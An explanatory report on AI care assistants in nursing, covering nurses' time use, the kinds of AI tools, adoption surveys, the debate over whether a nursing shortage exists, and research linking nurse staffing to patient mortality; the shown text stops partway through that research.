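# AI Care Assistants in Nursing: Effects on Staffing, Skills and Patient Safety

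## What nurses do and where AI enters their work

An AI care assistant is software that uses machine learning to do or support part of a nurse's work, such as charting, monitoring, advising patients or planning shifts. Most American hospitals now use at least one. Some people expect the software to relieve a shortage of nurses by taking over paperwork. Others expect hospitals to cut nursing hours and patients to lose nurses' oversight. A third group thinks the result depends on who controls the technology. All three views depend on assumptions about how nurses spend their time.

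A registered nurse is a licensed nurse who assesses patients, gives treatment and is responsible for the nursing care. Nursing assistants have shorter training and help with washing, eating, moving and basic measurements. Doctors diagnose patients and choose their treatment, but Phillips, Malliaris and Bakerjian (2021) estimate in *Nursing and Patient Safety* that a doctor spends perhaps 30 to 45 minutes a day with even a critically ill hospital patient. For the rest of the day, a nurse is usually the person who might notice a change in the patient's condition.

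### A twelve-hour shift

For *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026) sent observers to follow nurses on three general medicine wards at Alexandra Hospital in Singapore. The observers covered 48 whole shifts and used a tablet to time every task. The averages show how a registered nurse with four or five patients spends a day shift, from 8:30 a.m. to 8 p.m.

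She starts with handover, when the night nurse tells her what happened to each patient and what still needs doing. Handovers take 38 minutes of her shift. Then she assesses her patients, which involves measuring pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and observing and questioning them to find out, for example, whether someone is more confused than yesterday or a wound has leaked. In Singapore, enrolled nurses, who have less training, do most of the measuring. They spend 33 minutes a shift on it and she spends five, so she often gets the readings from the record.

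Medicines are her largest hands-on task, taking 88 minutes. She checks each drug and dose against the order and the patient, and catches other people's mistakes as she does. The Institute of Medicine's *Keeping Patients Safe* (2004) cites a six-month study of two hospitals in which nurses caught 86% of the medication errors that were intercepted before reaching the patient.

Charting takes longer. She spends 117 minutes entering data into the electronic health record, the computer system that holds each patient's chart, and 104 minutes reading it. Coordination takes almost three hours in total: 134 minutes talking with colleagues in person, 22 by phone or message, and 22 in team meetings. This includes following up on a scan, querying a prescription or persuading a doctor to come immediately.

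She also teaches patients. Someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, for example, has to learn to inject insulin before going home. *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* (Baker, Magee and Smith, 2019) points out that this teaching typically falls to nurses, who often have no time for it. The Singapore observers didn't record teaching separately, so it is presumably included in the 46 minutes she spends talking with patients.

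The remaining task is patient surveillance, the continuing watch for signs that a patient is getting worse. The observers logged six minutes of it by day and 41 by night. The six-minute figure is too low because most of the watching happens during other tasks. For example, a nurse handing over tablets may see that the patient can no longer hold the cup.

These times add up to 834 minutes, which is longer than the shift, because she was doing at least two things at once for 209 minutes and the observers counted the time for each. Sumner and colleagues report that indirect care, meaning work away from the patient, makes up 70% of registered nurses' summed task time, which is not the same as 70% of the shift.

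### Measuring the paperwork

The best-known figures come from an older American study of 767 nurses at 36 hospitals, covering more than 2,000 shifts, which Hendrich and Chow (2008) describe in *Maximizing the Impact of Nursing Care Quality*. The nurses wore radio tags that tracked their movements, and at random moments they recorded on a handheld computer what they were doing. Documentation, medicines and coordination took up 306 minutes of a ten-hour shift. Nursing practice took about three-quarters of the nurses' total time. Documentation made up 35.3% of that practice time, and physical assessment and surveillance only 7.2%, or roughly half an hour. The nurses also walked a median of three miles.

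Italian nurses divided their time rather differently. In *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026) observed morning and afternoon shifts on 13 wards in five teaching hospitals. They found that nurses spent 45% of recorded time on direct care, 24% on indirect care, 10% on organisational work and 21% on activities unrelated to patients.

In *Nursing documentation and its relationship with perceived nursing workload*, De Groot, De Veer and colleagues (2022) collected estimates of the share of their time that nurses spend on documentation: 17% in Britain, 26% in Canada, 25% to 41% in the United States and about 40% in the Netherlands. Some of this spread is real, and some arises because researchers define documentation differently. Some count only notes about patients, while others add staff planning and records of hours worked. In the Dutch survey of community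 nurses, those who spent more time on organisational paperwork felt a heavier workload from it, but the researchers found no such relationship for clinical notes.

Ivziku and colleagues argue against sorting nurses' work by where it happens. Planning care or briefing a doctor takes place away from the bed but still needs a registered nurse's judgement, so these studies don't show that half a nurse's day is clerical and ready to be automated. Much less of the day looks plainly misallocated. *Nurses' Time Allocation and Multitasking of Nursing Activities*, a time-and-motion study at an academic medical centre in the American Midwest, found that nurses spent about 10% of their time on tasks that they could delegate or that were not nursing at all. Neither figure measures how much time software could save, because a task that needs judgement may still involve a lot of typing that doesn't.

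### Counting nurses

Patients per nurse is the number of patients one registered nurse looks after at a time. Phillips and colleagues say five may suit an ordinary American ward, and one or two may suit intensive care. They also note that patients die more often as the number rises. *Relationship Between the Nurse–Patient Ratio and Adverse Events in Conventional Hospitalization Units* reports medians of about 11, taken across the full 24 hours, for a Spanish hospital between 2018 and 2023. Nursing homes have so few registered nurses that statisticians count minutes of nursing time instead. In 2020, the American average was 45 minutes of registered-nurse time per resident per day.

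Skill mix is the share of nursing hours worked by registered nurses rather than less trained staff. A ward that replaces one registered nurse with two assistants has more staff but a lower skill mix.

Both measures are less precise than they look. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses, explains that researchers often average staffing over a whole hospital and a whole year, which combines intensive care with ordinary wards and night shifts with day shifts. Hospitals also differ on whether they count senior nurses who have no patients of their own.

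Failure to rescue is a patient's death from a complication they might have survived had it been caught and treated in time. *Despite Clues, Failed to Rescue* (Ghaferi, 2017) explains why researchers care about it. Hospitals with the lowest and highest death rates after surgery had nearly identical rates of major complications, but 12.5% of patients with a complication died at the low-mortality hospitals, compared with 21.4% at the high-mortality ones.

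Ghaferi describes a 72-year-old woman who came in for a minor gynaecological procedure. The next day she had severe abdominal pain, which her team attributed to the operation, and a fast, irregular heartbeat, which they treated with a blood thinner. On the second evening she vomited blood. Her vital signs were normal, and nobody ordered blood tests or stopped the blood thinner. At 2 a.m. she vomited blood again and was confused. Staff ordered urgent tests but did not read the results until 6 a.m., and she died during the transfer to intensive care. Rescue depends on somebody noticing the signs and acting on them, but doctors missed them at least as much as nurses did, so more nursing alone might not have saved her.

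### The tools, by task

*AI Comes for Nursing*, a critical report from the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), counts patient-scoring programs as AI if they learn patterns from data. It excludes older charts such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which add up points using rules that experts set in advance.

Ambient documentation software drafts chart entries from bedside conversation picked up by a microphone, and the nurse corrects and approves them. Other programs summarize the existing chart. Nurses got these tools later than doctors did. In April 2025, the American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* reported that Epic, a leading supplier of health record software, was still piloting pre-filled entries for nurses with Microsoft and the start-up Abridge. That year, UCLA Health was testing chart summaries with a small group of nurses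 and planned to add voice-drafted notes later.

Some AI models predict which patients will deteriorate. They use vital signs, laboratory results and other data from the record to produce a risk score or an alert. Hospitals call these early warning systems, a name that also covers older point scores. The nurse decides whether to check on the patient, repeat the measurements or call a doctor. The models can also show which patients need less attention. The University of California describes one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For a time, every emergency patient had to go through a laborious routine of fluids and repeated checks. With the model, staff can identify those at low risk and concentrate on the rest.

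**Camera monitoring systems** use video, sound or movement in the room, typically to warn that a patient is trying to get out of bed. Someone then has to get there before the patient falls. Hospitals have experimented with sensors, microphones and motion-sensing cameras for years. Linking the data to patients' medical records is newer, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

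**Talking to patients.** A chatbot, phone agent or on-screen figure responds to what the patient says with questions, explanations or instructions. The Associated Press has reported on Xoltar, a company working with the Mayo Clinic on a program that teaches people to manage chronic pain. Xoltar's avatars register facial expressions and body language as well as words. Patients act on the output of these tools directly, so a nurse may see the advice only afterwards, if at all.

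Wells, McIntyre and Boston-Leary, in *The pursuit of equity in nurse staffing and AI*, divide shift planning into hiring, scheduling and assigning patients to nurses. An AI program can use expected patient numbers, nurses' skills and their requests for time off to produce a roster or a list of assignments. Managers put it into effect, or should be able to change it. HCA, a large American hospital chain, says more than 130 of its hospitals use its scheduling program, Timpani, according to the Chinese news service 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026).

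The terms "virtual nurse" and "AI nurse" can be confused. A virtual nurse is a human nurse who works with hospital patients by video from another location, for example handling discharge paperwork or watching several rooms for falls, while an "AI nurse" is a program. Both appear in Wells and Park's account of "Susan", a fictional nurse whose night shift they assembled from real nurses' experiences. A virtual nurse she has never met sends her to a patient at risk of falling. An old man throws a shoe at the AI nurse, which runs on a wall screen and is supposed to explain to patients how to go home.

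### How common the tools are

Prediction is the most established use of AI. In 2024, 71% of surveyed American hospitals used predictive AI within their health records, up from 66% a year earlier, and 92% of those used it to forecast how inpatients would fare, according to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025). Predictive AI was much more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* Generative AI, which writes text, was less common overall. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had it in their health records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Today's figures are probably higher.

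Surveys of nurses themselves are more recent:

- Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), from a nurse-hiring company, has 44% of American nurses using AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier, mostly for documentation, patient education and looking things up.
- Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* has the share of nurses who use it several times a day doubling in a year, from 16% to 32%.
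- TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports a global survey by the publisher Elsevier, in which 41% of nurses used AI for work, against 57% of doctors.

All three surveys come from companies that do business in health care, and they asked different questions. They also miss some AI use, because a nurse whose ward runs a sepsis model in the background may well answer that she does not use AI.

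### Two kinds of human oversight

Hospitals that adopt these tools tend to promise that a human will stay in charge. That can mean patient surveillance, where a nurse watches the patient, or checking the tool, where a nurse reviews what an AI system writes or recommends before it affects care. Susan checks the tool when she looks for errors in AI-written summaries for one of her patients.

A hospital can require nurses to review AI output and still leave them less time for each patient. Suppose a ward with five patients per nurse brings in note-drafting software and a model that predicts patient deterioration. A nurse must read and sign every draft and respond to every alert. Because notes now take less time, management raises the load to seven patients per nurse. Over a twelve-hour shift, that cuts the time available for each patient from 144 minutes to 103. An auditor would still find that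 the nurse had signed every draft and responded to every alert.

If Ghaferi's patient were on that ward on the evening she first vomited blood, the model would have no new numbers to work with, because her vital signs were normal and nobody had taken new blood. It might or might not have raised an alert over the morning's results. The afternoon's draft note would accurately record pain after an operation, and the nurse would be right to sign it. But the nurse would have been in the room too briefly to see that the woman looked worse than she did at noon, and could not learn this by checking the draft more carefully. If the hospital had stayed at five patients per nurse, the nurse could have spent any time the software saved with this patient.

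## The case that AI relieves a shortage of nurses

Hospital executives who buy AI care assistants mostly present them as help for a nursing workforce they cannot expand. Terry McDonnell, chief nurse executive at Duke University Health System, says in *Will AI Replace Nurses?* (Hatfield, 2025) that the hope is for AI to be "a plus one". McDonnell expects software to search policies and literature for nurses, and cameras to help them prevent falls.

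Some American officials are more enthusiastic. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) is the federal agency that forecasts the supply of health workers. In *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025), part of the guide to its forecasting model, it writes that AI could "revolutionize every aspect of health care delivery". Its examples include chatbots that monitor patients around the clock, remind them to take medicines and give basic advice. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as health secretary, described an AI nurse whose care was "just as good" as a human's. His claim that the Cleveland Clinic had developed one was false, as the Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* points out.

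The argument has four premises:

1. There are too few nurses for the care people need.
2. Much of a nurse's shift goes on work that doesn't need a nurse.
3. AI can do that work safely.
4. The time saved goes back to patients, or covers posts that hospitals can't fill.

Nurses spend a lot of time charting, although only about a tenth of their time goes on tasks they could clearly hand to someone else. Only trials can show whether software does the work safely and saves time. Managers decide how to use any time saved, and an hour spent covering an unfilled post can't also be spent sitting with a patient. Japanese care homes, which turned to robots when they couldn't find enough carers, have already faced that choice.

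### How many nurses are missing

The World Health Organization's *State of the world's nursing report 2025* estimates that the world was short of 6.2 million nurses in 2020 and 5.8 million in 2023, and projects a shortage of 4.1 million in 2030, according to EMPHNET's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals*. Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean will account for nearly 70% of the 2030 shortage, up from 58% in 2020, according to Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage* (2025). By these figures, the shortage in those two regions falls from about 3.6 million nurses in 2020 to 2.9 million in 2030, while the shortage elsewhere more than halves, from 2.6 million to 1.2 million.

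HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) projects a US shortage of 267,330 full-time registered nurses in 2028, or 8% of the number needed, shrinking to 108,960, or 3%, by 2038. The projected shortage varies by location, with rural areas 24% short in 2028 and metropolitan areas 5% short. By 2038, California is projected to lack 22% of the nurses it needs, while Wyoming is projected to have 79% more than it needs.

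HRSA gets these figures from two simulations, one of supply and one of demand. HRSA's *IV. Nursing Model Components* (2024) explains how they worked in the previous round. The supply model starts with nurses who answered a national survey, each weighted to represent many others. For each simulated year, it adds about 193,000 newly qualified registered nurses, removes nurses who retire or change careers, moves some between states and adjusts working hours for age. In the model, 1.53% of nurses under 50 leave nursing for good each year. For older nurses, HRSA uses the retirement plans they report.

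The demand model uses people's age, health, income and insurance to predict how many hospital days, emergency visits and other care they will use. It then multiplies each amount by a staffing level, such as the number of nurses per hospital day in the starting year, and holds that level constant for the whole forecast. If wards had too few nurses in the starting year, the model mostly builds the same understaffing into its estimate of how much nursing people will need.

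HRSA does make one correction to its estimate of demand, for unfilled posts. It treats a hospital vacancy rate of 8% as normal. The rate was 17% in 2022, so HRSA added the other nine percentage points to demand as missing nurses. For nursing homes, it estimated the shortage from the fall in staffing since 2019. Altogether, it assumed that the country was already short of 196,503 registered nurses.

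This assumption can turn a projected surplus into a shortage. Suppose a region has 91 nurses at work and HRSA adds nine for vacancies, putting the number needed at 100. Over the next 15 years, the amount of hospital care grows by 10% and the number of nurses rises to 105. The region then needs 110 nurses and is five short. Without the nine vacancies, it would need only about 100 and have a surplus of five. Nationally, the shortage projected for 2038 is smaller than the one HRSA assumed for 2022. If the latest projections started from a similar figure, the assumption accounts for the entire 2038 shortage.

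The forecasts also vary. In November 2022, HRSA's *Nursing Workforce Projections Factsheet* projected that supply would catch up with demand by 2035. By early 2024, HRSA expected a 9% shortage in 2036, or 337,970 nurses (American Hospital Association, 2024). HRSA used to assume that supply matched demand at the start of the projection period, so counting vacancies probably explains part of the increase. It now expects a 3% shortage in 2038. A study in JAMA Health Forum, summarized by OR Manager (2024), forecast 4.56 million registered nurses by 2035, about a million more than HRSA expects even in 2038. The two forecasts may use different definitions of a full-time nurse, but a difference of about a million nurses makes it hard to be confident about a shortage of 109,000.

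Even if HRSA is right, AI would have to do a lot to close the gap. In 2028 it would need to take over 8% of all nursing work, almost an hour of every twelve-hour shift, and patients would get none of that time. The Singapore nurses in Sumner and colleagues' study spent about twice that long entering data. In rural America, AI would have to take over nearly three hours of every twelve, more than those nurses spent on data entry.

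### When the alternative is no care

The argument is strongest where no nurse is available, because an AI system that is worse than a nurse can still be better than nothing.

Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, sells voice agents that talk to patients. Its chief executive, Munjal Shah, believes they can reach people hospitals now lose track of. *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, from NEJM AI Grand Rounds, gives the example of a patient who misses a lung cancer screening despite the hospital's reminders.

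Staff at the University of Arkansas's medical centre in Little Rock have to make hundreds of calls a week to prepare patients for surgery. They ask about medicines, heart conditions and sleep apnoea, all of which matter for the anaesthetic. Many patients answer only in the evening, between dinner and their children's bedtime. In January 2025 the hospital began using an AI assistant from the company Qventus to contact patients, collect their records and summarize them for staff, according to Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*.

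Whether an AI caller helps patients depends on how many of them nurses would otherwise phone. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital sends 1,000 patients home and 30 of them take a medicine wrongly. Nurses have time to phone 100 patients, so they find about three of the 30. An AI caller that phones all 1,000 and spots 60% of the problems finds 18. But if nurses at a second, otherwise identical hospital already phone everyone and find 27, switching to the same AI caller would leave nine more patients taking a medicine wrongly. A trial showing that the AI caller is worse than a nurse would be a good reason for the second hospital to reject it, but not for the first.

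An AI call can be worse than no call, though, because a patient it wrongly reassures may not ring the doctor she would otherwise have rung. When the AI does find a problem, somebody has to take over, and the places with the greatest need, such as rural counties and much of Africa, have the fewest people to do so. Nursing researchers also told Euronews that such programs may suit people who are fairly healthy and look after themselves, while Roschelle Fritz of the University of California, Davis pointed out that very sick people use most of the health care. Shah himself describes a hospice project in which the technology didn't give families the emotional support they needed.

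A hospital may also have no nurse available because it has decided not to pay for one. A hospital whose patients answer the phone at 7 p.m., for example, could hire nurses to work evenings. If it could find them, a comparison with an AI assistant should include the option of hiring them and its cost.

### Nine dollars an hour

In March 2024, when Hippocratic AI announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia, its website still compared its AI agents, at less than $9 an hour, with registered nurses, at $90, according to Popular Science's *Silicon Valley wants to deploy AI nursebots to handle your care*. Nurses earned an average of $38.74 an hour in 2022. Employers also pay for benefits and sometimes agency fees, but $90 still seems high. Other reports compared the $9 with wages of about $40. Shah presented the partnership as a way to ease staff shortages, according to HLTH (2024).

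Euronews reported that by 2025 the company had dropped the comparison and was emphasizing how carefully it tested its agents. Shah now refuses to call an AI agent a nurse. The company's profile in a grant announcement from the American Nurses Foundation focuses on bringing medical expertise to everyone.

Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* page still advertises an hourly rate, with administrative calls from $5 an hour. It also advertises Nurse Co-Pilot, a voice agent for hospital inpatients. In November 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced a new model with "bedside intuition" and lower prices. The company trained it on more than 323 million conversations with patients, according to *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026).

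An hour of AI and an hour of nursing are different services. Customers pay only for the time an agent spends interacting with patients, according to Sacra's investor profile *Hippocratic AI*. A nurse's hourly wage also covers what the nurse notices between rooms and having someone responsible if things go wrong. An AI caller that hands difficult patients to a nurse also takes some of that nurse's time, which the $9 hourly price doesn't include.

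More importantly, the price comparison doesn't support the claim that AI relieves a shortage. If nobody would otherwise have phoned a patient, the hospital spends an extra $9 an hour by using AI and has to decide whether the calls are worth it. It saves $31 an hour only if it would otherwise have paid a nurse to make the calls. A company can say that its agents make calls nobody else would make, or that they make calls more cheaply than nurses do, but not both about the same call. Dropping the comparison made Hippocratic AI's case more consistent as well as more tactful.

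### Enough nurses, too few acceptable jobs

Nurses' unions deny that there is a shortage of nurses, as do Wells and Park of the AI Now Institute, who call it a myth. They say the country has plenty of licensed nurses but too few jobs that those nurses are willing to do. Jeff Doucette, chief nursing officer at the analytics company Press Ganey, says much the same in the Wall Street Journal, where *Nurses Are in High Demand—but They're Quitting in Droves* (Chen, 2026) describes nurses leaving because of understaffing and violence.

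About 7 million Americans hold an active licence as a registered or practical nurse (a practical nurse has shorter training). There are only about 4 million jobs for them, according to *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage* (Semuels, 2026). The supply of new nurses is also growing. In 2025, 280,308 people passed the licensing exams, 34% more than in 2016. The Roosevelt Institute reports an even wider gap among registered nurses, with 5.6 million licensed and 2.3 million employed, but its employment figure seems too low, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 3.4 million registered-nurse jobs.

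Not all of the roughly 3 million remaining licence holders are waiting for a better offer. Some have retired, and HRSA found that 85% of registered nurses under 50 were already working in nursing or looking for a nursing job. But the critics' argument doesn't require all of them to take nursing jobs. About one in eleven would be enough to fill the shortage HRSA projects for 2028, if they worked full time and lived where nurses are needed.

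People who believe in the shortage often cite the number of job openings. *Nursing Shortage factsheet*, from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing, gives 189,100 openings a year for registered nurses through 2034. But most professions have openings whenever people retire or leave, and HRSA assumes that about 193,000 new registered nurses qualify each year, which roughly matches the number of openings.

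A nursing post may be vacant because no nurse exists to fill it or because nurses have rejected the pay and workload. HRSA's model can't be used to distinguish the two because it leaves out wages. HRSA acknowledges that a growing shortage would presumably push up pay, which would attract more nurses and make employers want fewer. Vacancy counts also leave out posts that hospitals have abolished. Ariana Lucio, a nurse and union member in El Paso, told Semuels that her hospital had eliminated the clerk who answered phones and handled paperwork on her unit, and that nurses now do those jobs. So other staff used to do some of the work that doesn't need a nurse, and a hospital could hire a clerk to do it again.

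Karen Lasater of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues surveyed 50,044 hospital nurses in New York and Illinois. Semuels reports that about a third were dissatisfied and intended to leave their employer. More than two-thirds said they had too few colleagues, up from 57% before the pandemic, and the average load on ordinary medical and surgical wards had risen from 5.7 to six patients per nurse. In a national survey by the state nursing boards, 22% of nurses planned to retire within five years and another 18% planned to leave for other reasons, especially stress and burnout, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand to swell*.

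A nurse who leaves one hospital for another adds to turnover but doesn't reduce the national supply. Chen reports that even fifteen years ago, 11% of bedside nurses left their jobs each year, far more than the 1.53% of younger nurses who HRSA now says are leaving the profession. The 18% who plan to quit for reasons other than retirement amount to well over 3% a year, which is also above HRSA's figure. The surveys cover different ages and years, but nurses seem to plan to leave nursing more often than they actually leave.

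The critics have the stronger argument for the United States as a whole. The number of registered nurses grew by 9.4% between 2020 and 2024, according to HRSA's *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025), yet the nurses in Lasater's survey were each caring for more patients. An older and sicker population could explain some of that increase, but a simple lack of nurses can't easily explain it. The case for a shortage is much stronger in rural areas and in poor countries, because nurses who work elsewhere are not much help to clinics there.

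### What AI would do under each explanation

If nurses are scarce, hospitals have money for posts that they can't fill. Time saved by AI then makes up for the missing nurses, and nobody loses a job because those posts were already empty. Vacancies should fall without any rise in patients per nurse. Higher pay would mostly move nurses between hospitals.

If acceptable jobs are scarce, the effect of AI depends on whether it makes the job better. If a hospital uses software to cut typing and lets nurses keep the time, some former nurses may return, which would increase the supply of nurses as well as saving their time. If it instead uses the software to give each nurse more patients, it will probably drive some of them out. Its vacancies will then rise, and the case for buying more AI will seem stronger. Katie Wells of AI Now worries about this more than about job losses. In Proof News' *Nurses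 Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, she said the main threat at present was the "degradation" of care jobs.

Vacancy rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because a hospital can lower its rate by deleting unfilled posts. It would be more useful to know how many patients each nurse has after the software arrives, and whether experienced nurses stay. Even then, some cases will be hard to classify. Paige Campbell, a nurse in Florida, left her emergency department after a patient strangled her, and took a job monitoring patients remotely. The technology let her keep working with patients, but did nothing to make her willing to work in the emergency department.

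## The case that AI takes the place of nurses and their judgement

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, thinks hospitals will use AI to take nurses away from the bedside. The union had nearly 225,000 members when its executive director addressed a Senate forum on AI (Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). In *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care*, it accuses the hospital industry of putting cheap labour ahead of patients' needs, with help from Silicon Valley and Wall Street. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that the union's leaders accept that AI could help nurses, but would rather have a federal law limiting the number of patients per nurse.

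Its affiliate, the New York State Nurses Association, wants the tools to be tested and regulated, and health workers to have a direct say in their use (NYSNA). Some of its members carried signs reading "Pay me like one of your AI robots" when they went on strike in early 2026.

The unions also object to how AI affects the nurses who remain. Software now drafts some care plans, which registered nurses used to write. In a December 2025 statement, National Nurses United said the technology was meant to "fragment, deskill, and replace" nursing. In the union's 2024 survey of its members, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome or discharge date said they couldn't change a score they disagreed with. The figure may be too high for nurses in general, because the respondents belonged to a union that was campaigning against these tools.

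The argument depends partly on the claims that patients are safer with more registered nurses at the bedside and that employers who are short of money will use any time saved to cut nursing jobs. The AI Now Institute points to cuts in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, and says hospitals use AI to justify eliminating jobs. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports that Montefiore, a New York hospital, laid off 12 nurses after introducing an AI tool, but denies that the tool replaced them. The institute also suspects that AI tools may raise hospitals' costs through subscriptions and the labour of installing them. If so, a hospital might cut nurses before finding out that AI is a poor way to save money.

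The remaining claim is that software can't do what the missing nurse did. National Nurses United gives the examples of noticing a patient's skin tone, manner and the smell of their breath. Its *Risky Business* describes an automated handover that left out a drug treatment because someone had recorded it in the wrong part of the chart. The nurse taking over, Breslin, knew that patients with this patient's condition normally got certain drugs, and searched the notes until he found the entry. The case is a good example of what a nurse adds, although spoken handovers leave things out too.

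The argument that replacing nurses with AI endangers patients depends largely on the claim that extra nurses make patients safer, which researchers have studied for more than twenty years. If that claim were false, nurses could still lose their jobs to AI, but the threat to patients would be much smaller.

### Seven per cent

In the best-known study, *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues asked 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals how many patients they had looked after on their last shift. The average for each hospital ranged from four to eight. They then looked up what had happened to 232,342 patients who had general, orthopaedic or vascular surgery at those hospitals in 1998 and 1999.

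For each additional patient per nurse, the odds of dying within 30 days of admission were 7% higher, with a margin of error from 3% to 12%. The odds of failure to rescue were also 7% higher.

The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. About 20 in every 1,000 of the Pennsylvania patients died and 980 survived, so the odds were 20/980, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.07 gives odds of 0.0218, or 21.4 deaths per 1,000. One more patient per nurse therefore meant between one and two more deaths per 1,000 patients, not an extra 7% of patients dying, which would be 70 per 1,000.

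Each additional patient per nurse multiplies the odds of death by 1.07, so four more multiply them by 1.31. Aiken and colleagues estimated that if every hospital had eight patients per nurse instead of four, five more patients in every 1,000 would die, which is more than 1,000 additional deaths among all the patients in the study.

Nurses with more patients were also more likely to be burnt out. Of those who were both burnt out and dissatisfied, 43% planned to leave their job within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither.

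### What else good hospitals have

A hospital that can afford more nurses can probably also afford better equipment and more doctors, and those could be keeping its patients alive. This is called confounding, where another factor, here the hospital's money, affects both the supposed cause and the result.

In the Pennsylvania data, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 14% higher odds of death before any adjustment. The figure fell to 7% after Aiken and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each hospital's size, teaching status and technology. The factors they could measure therefore accounted for about half the original association, and factors they couldn't measure might account for some of the rest. They also acknowledged that the causation could run the other way, if nurses leave hospitals where patients do badly.

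Confounding can also hide a benefit. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) points out that hospitals assign more nurses to the sickest patients. Intensive care units, for example, have the most nurses per patient and many deaths because their patients are so ill. Researchers adjust for illness, but hospital records describe it only roughly. Since the two biases work in opposite directions, the true figure could be above or below 7%.

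Other comparisons between hospitals give very different answers:

- Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2016), in *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, compared 137 English hospital trusts. Once they took the number of doctors into account, the link between registered nurses and deaths was no longer statistically significant.
- A study of eight hospitals in Catalonia, *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, found a 59% lower risk of death among patients who had at least about 90% of the nursing hours they needed. It is hard to believe that staffing alone does so much.
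- In Washington State (2023), acute hospitals with more patients per member of staff had more adverse events but not more deaths. Those with a higher share of nurses had fewer deaths but not fewer adverse events.

Reviews of the research are mixed too. In *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, seven of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to fewer deaths, mostly with small effects. In *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?*, eight of 16 studies found no significant link with deaths in hospital. Pooling results can help detect real effects that individual studies are too small to show. *The association of registered nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* (2007) combined 28 studies and found that an additional full-time nurse per patient day was associated with 16% lower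 odds of death for surgical patients and 6% lower odds for medical patients. But pooling doesn't remove confounding shared by most of the studies.

### The same ward on different days

Aiken's study is cross-sectional, meaning it compares many hospitals over a single period. Longitudinal studies follow patients over time, and the better ones compare the same ward on different days. A ward's equipment, layout and managers change little from one day to the next, so they can't explain why more patients die after a day with too few nurses.

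In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) measured nurse staffing shift by shift at a large American teaching hospital, using data on 197,961 admissions and 176,696 eight-hour shifts. For each shift, the hospital's system calculated how many hours of registered nursing the patients needed. The researchers counted a shift as short if nurses worked at least eight hours less than that, the equivalent of one missing nurse. About 16% of shifts were short.

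Each understaffed shift was associated with a 2% higher hazard of death, which is the chance of dying at a given moment among patients still in the hospital. More than a third of patients had three or more such shifts, and three correspond to a hazard about 6% higher. Among patients who never went to intensive care, each understaffed shift in the first five days was associated with a 12% higher hazard. The hospital was generally well staffed, and only 61% as many patients died as researchers would expect from their diagnoses, so poor management overall is unlikely to explain the link.

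English studies have found effects in the same direction. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) followed 138,133 patients at one hospital and found a 3% higher hazard of death for each of the first five days on which a ward had less registered-nurse time per patient than usual. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) put the increase at 8% a day among 626,313 patients at four trusts. Patients in that study whose first days were all understaffed also stayed in hospital 69% longer. A modest shortfall in nursing seems unlikely to cause so large a difference, so the study's method may not have removed every other difference between the patients.

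*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) examined deaths on 53 wards in three London hospitals. On average, a ward had at least one death on 62 of every 1,000 days. One more registered nurse working a 12-hour shift was associated with 9.6% lower odds of a death on the ward that day, which would lower the figure to about 56 days. The result only just reached statistical significance.

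The time of day when a ward is understaffed may also matter. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) found 20% higher odds of death among patients in Japan whose wards were understaffed by day, but no clear difference for evenings and nights. They suggest that daytime nurses catch deterioration earlier, but warn that 82 wards may be too few to detect an effect at night.

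Comparing a ward with itself doesn't remove confounders that change from day to day. Doctors may be scarce on the same days as nurses, for example, or several very ill patients may arrive at once. Griffiths and colleagues checked whether weekends or influenza explained their result, and neither did. Needleman and colleagues couldn't identify patients who had asked not to be resuscitated.

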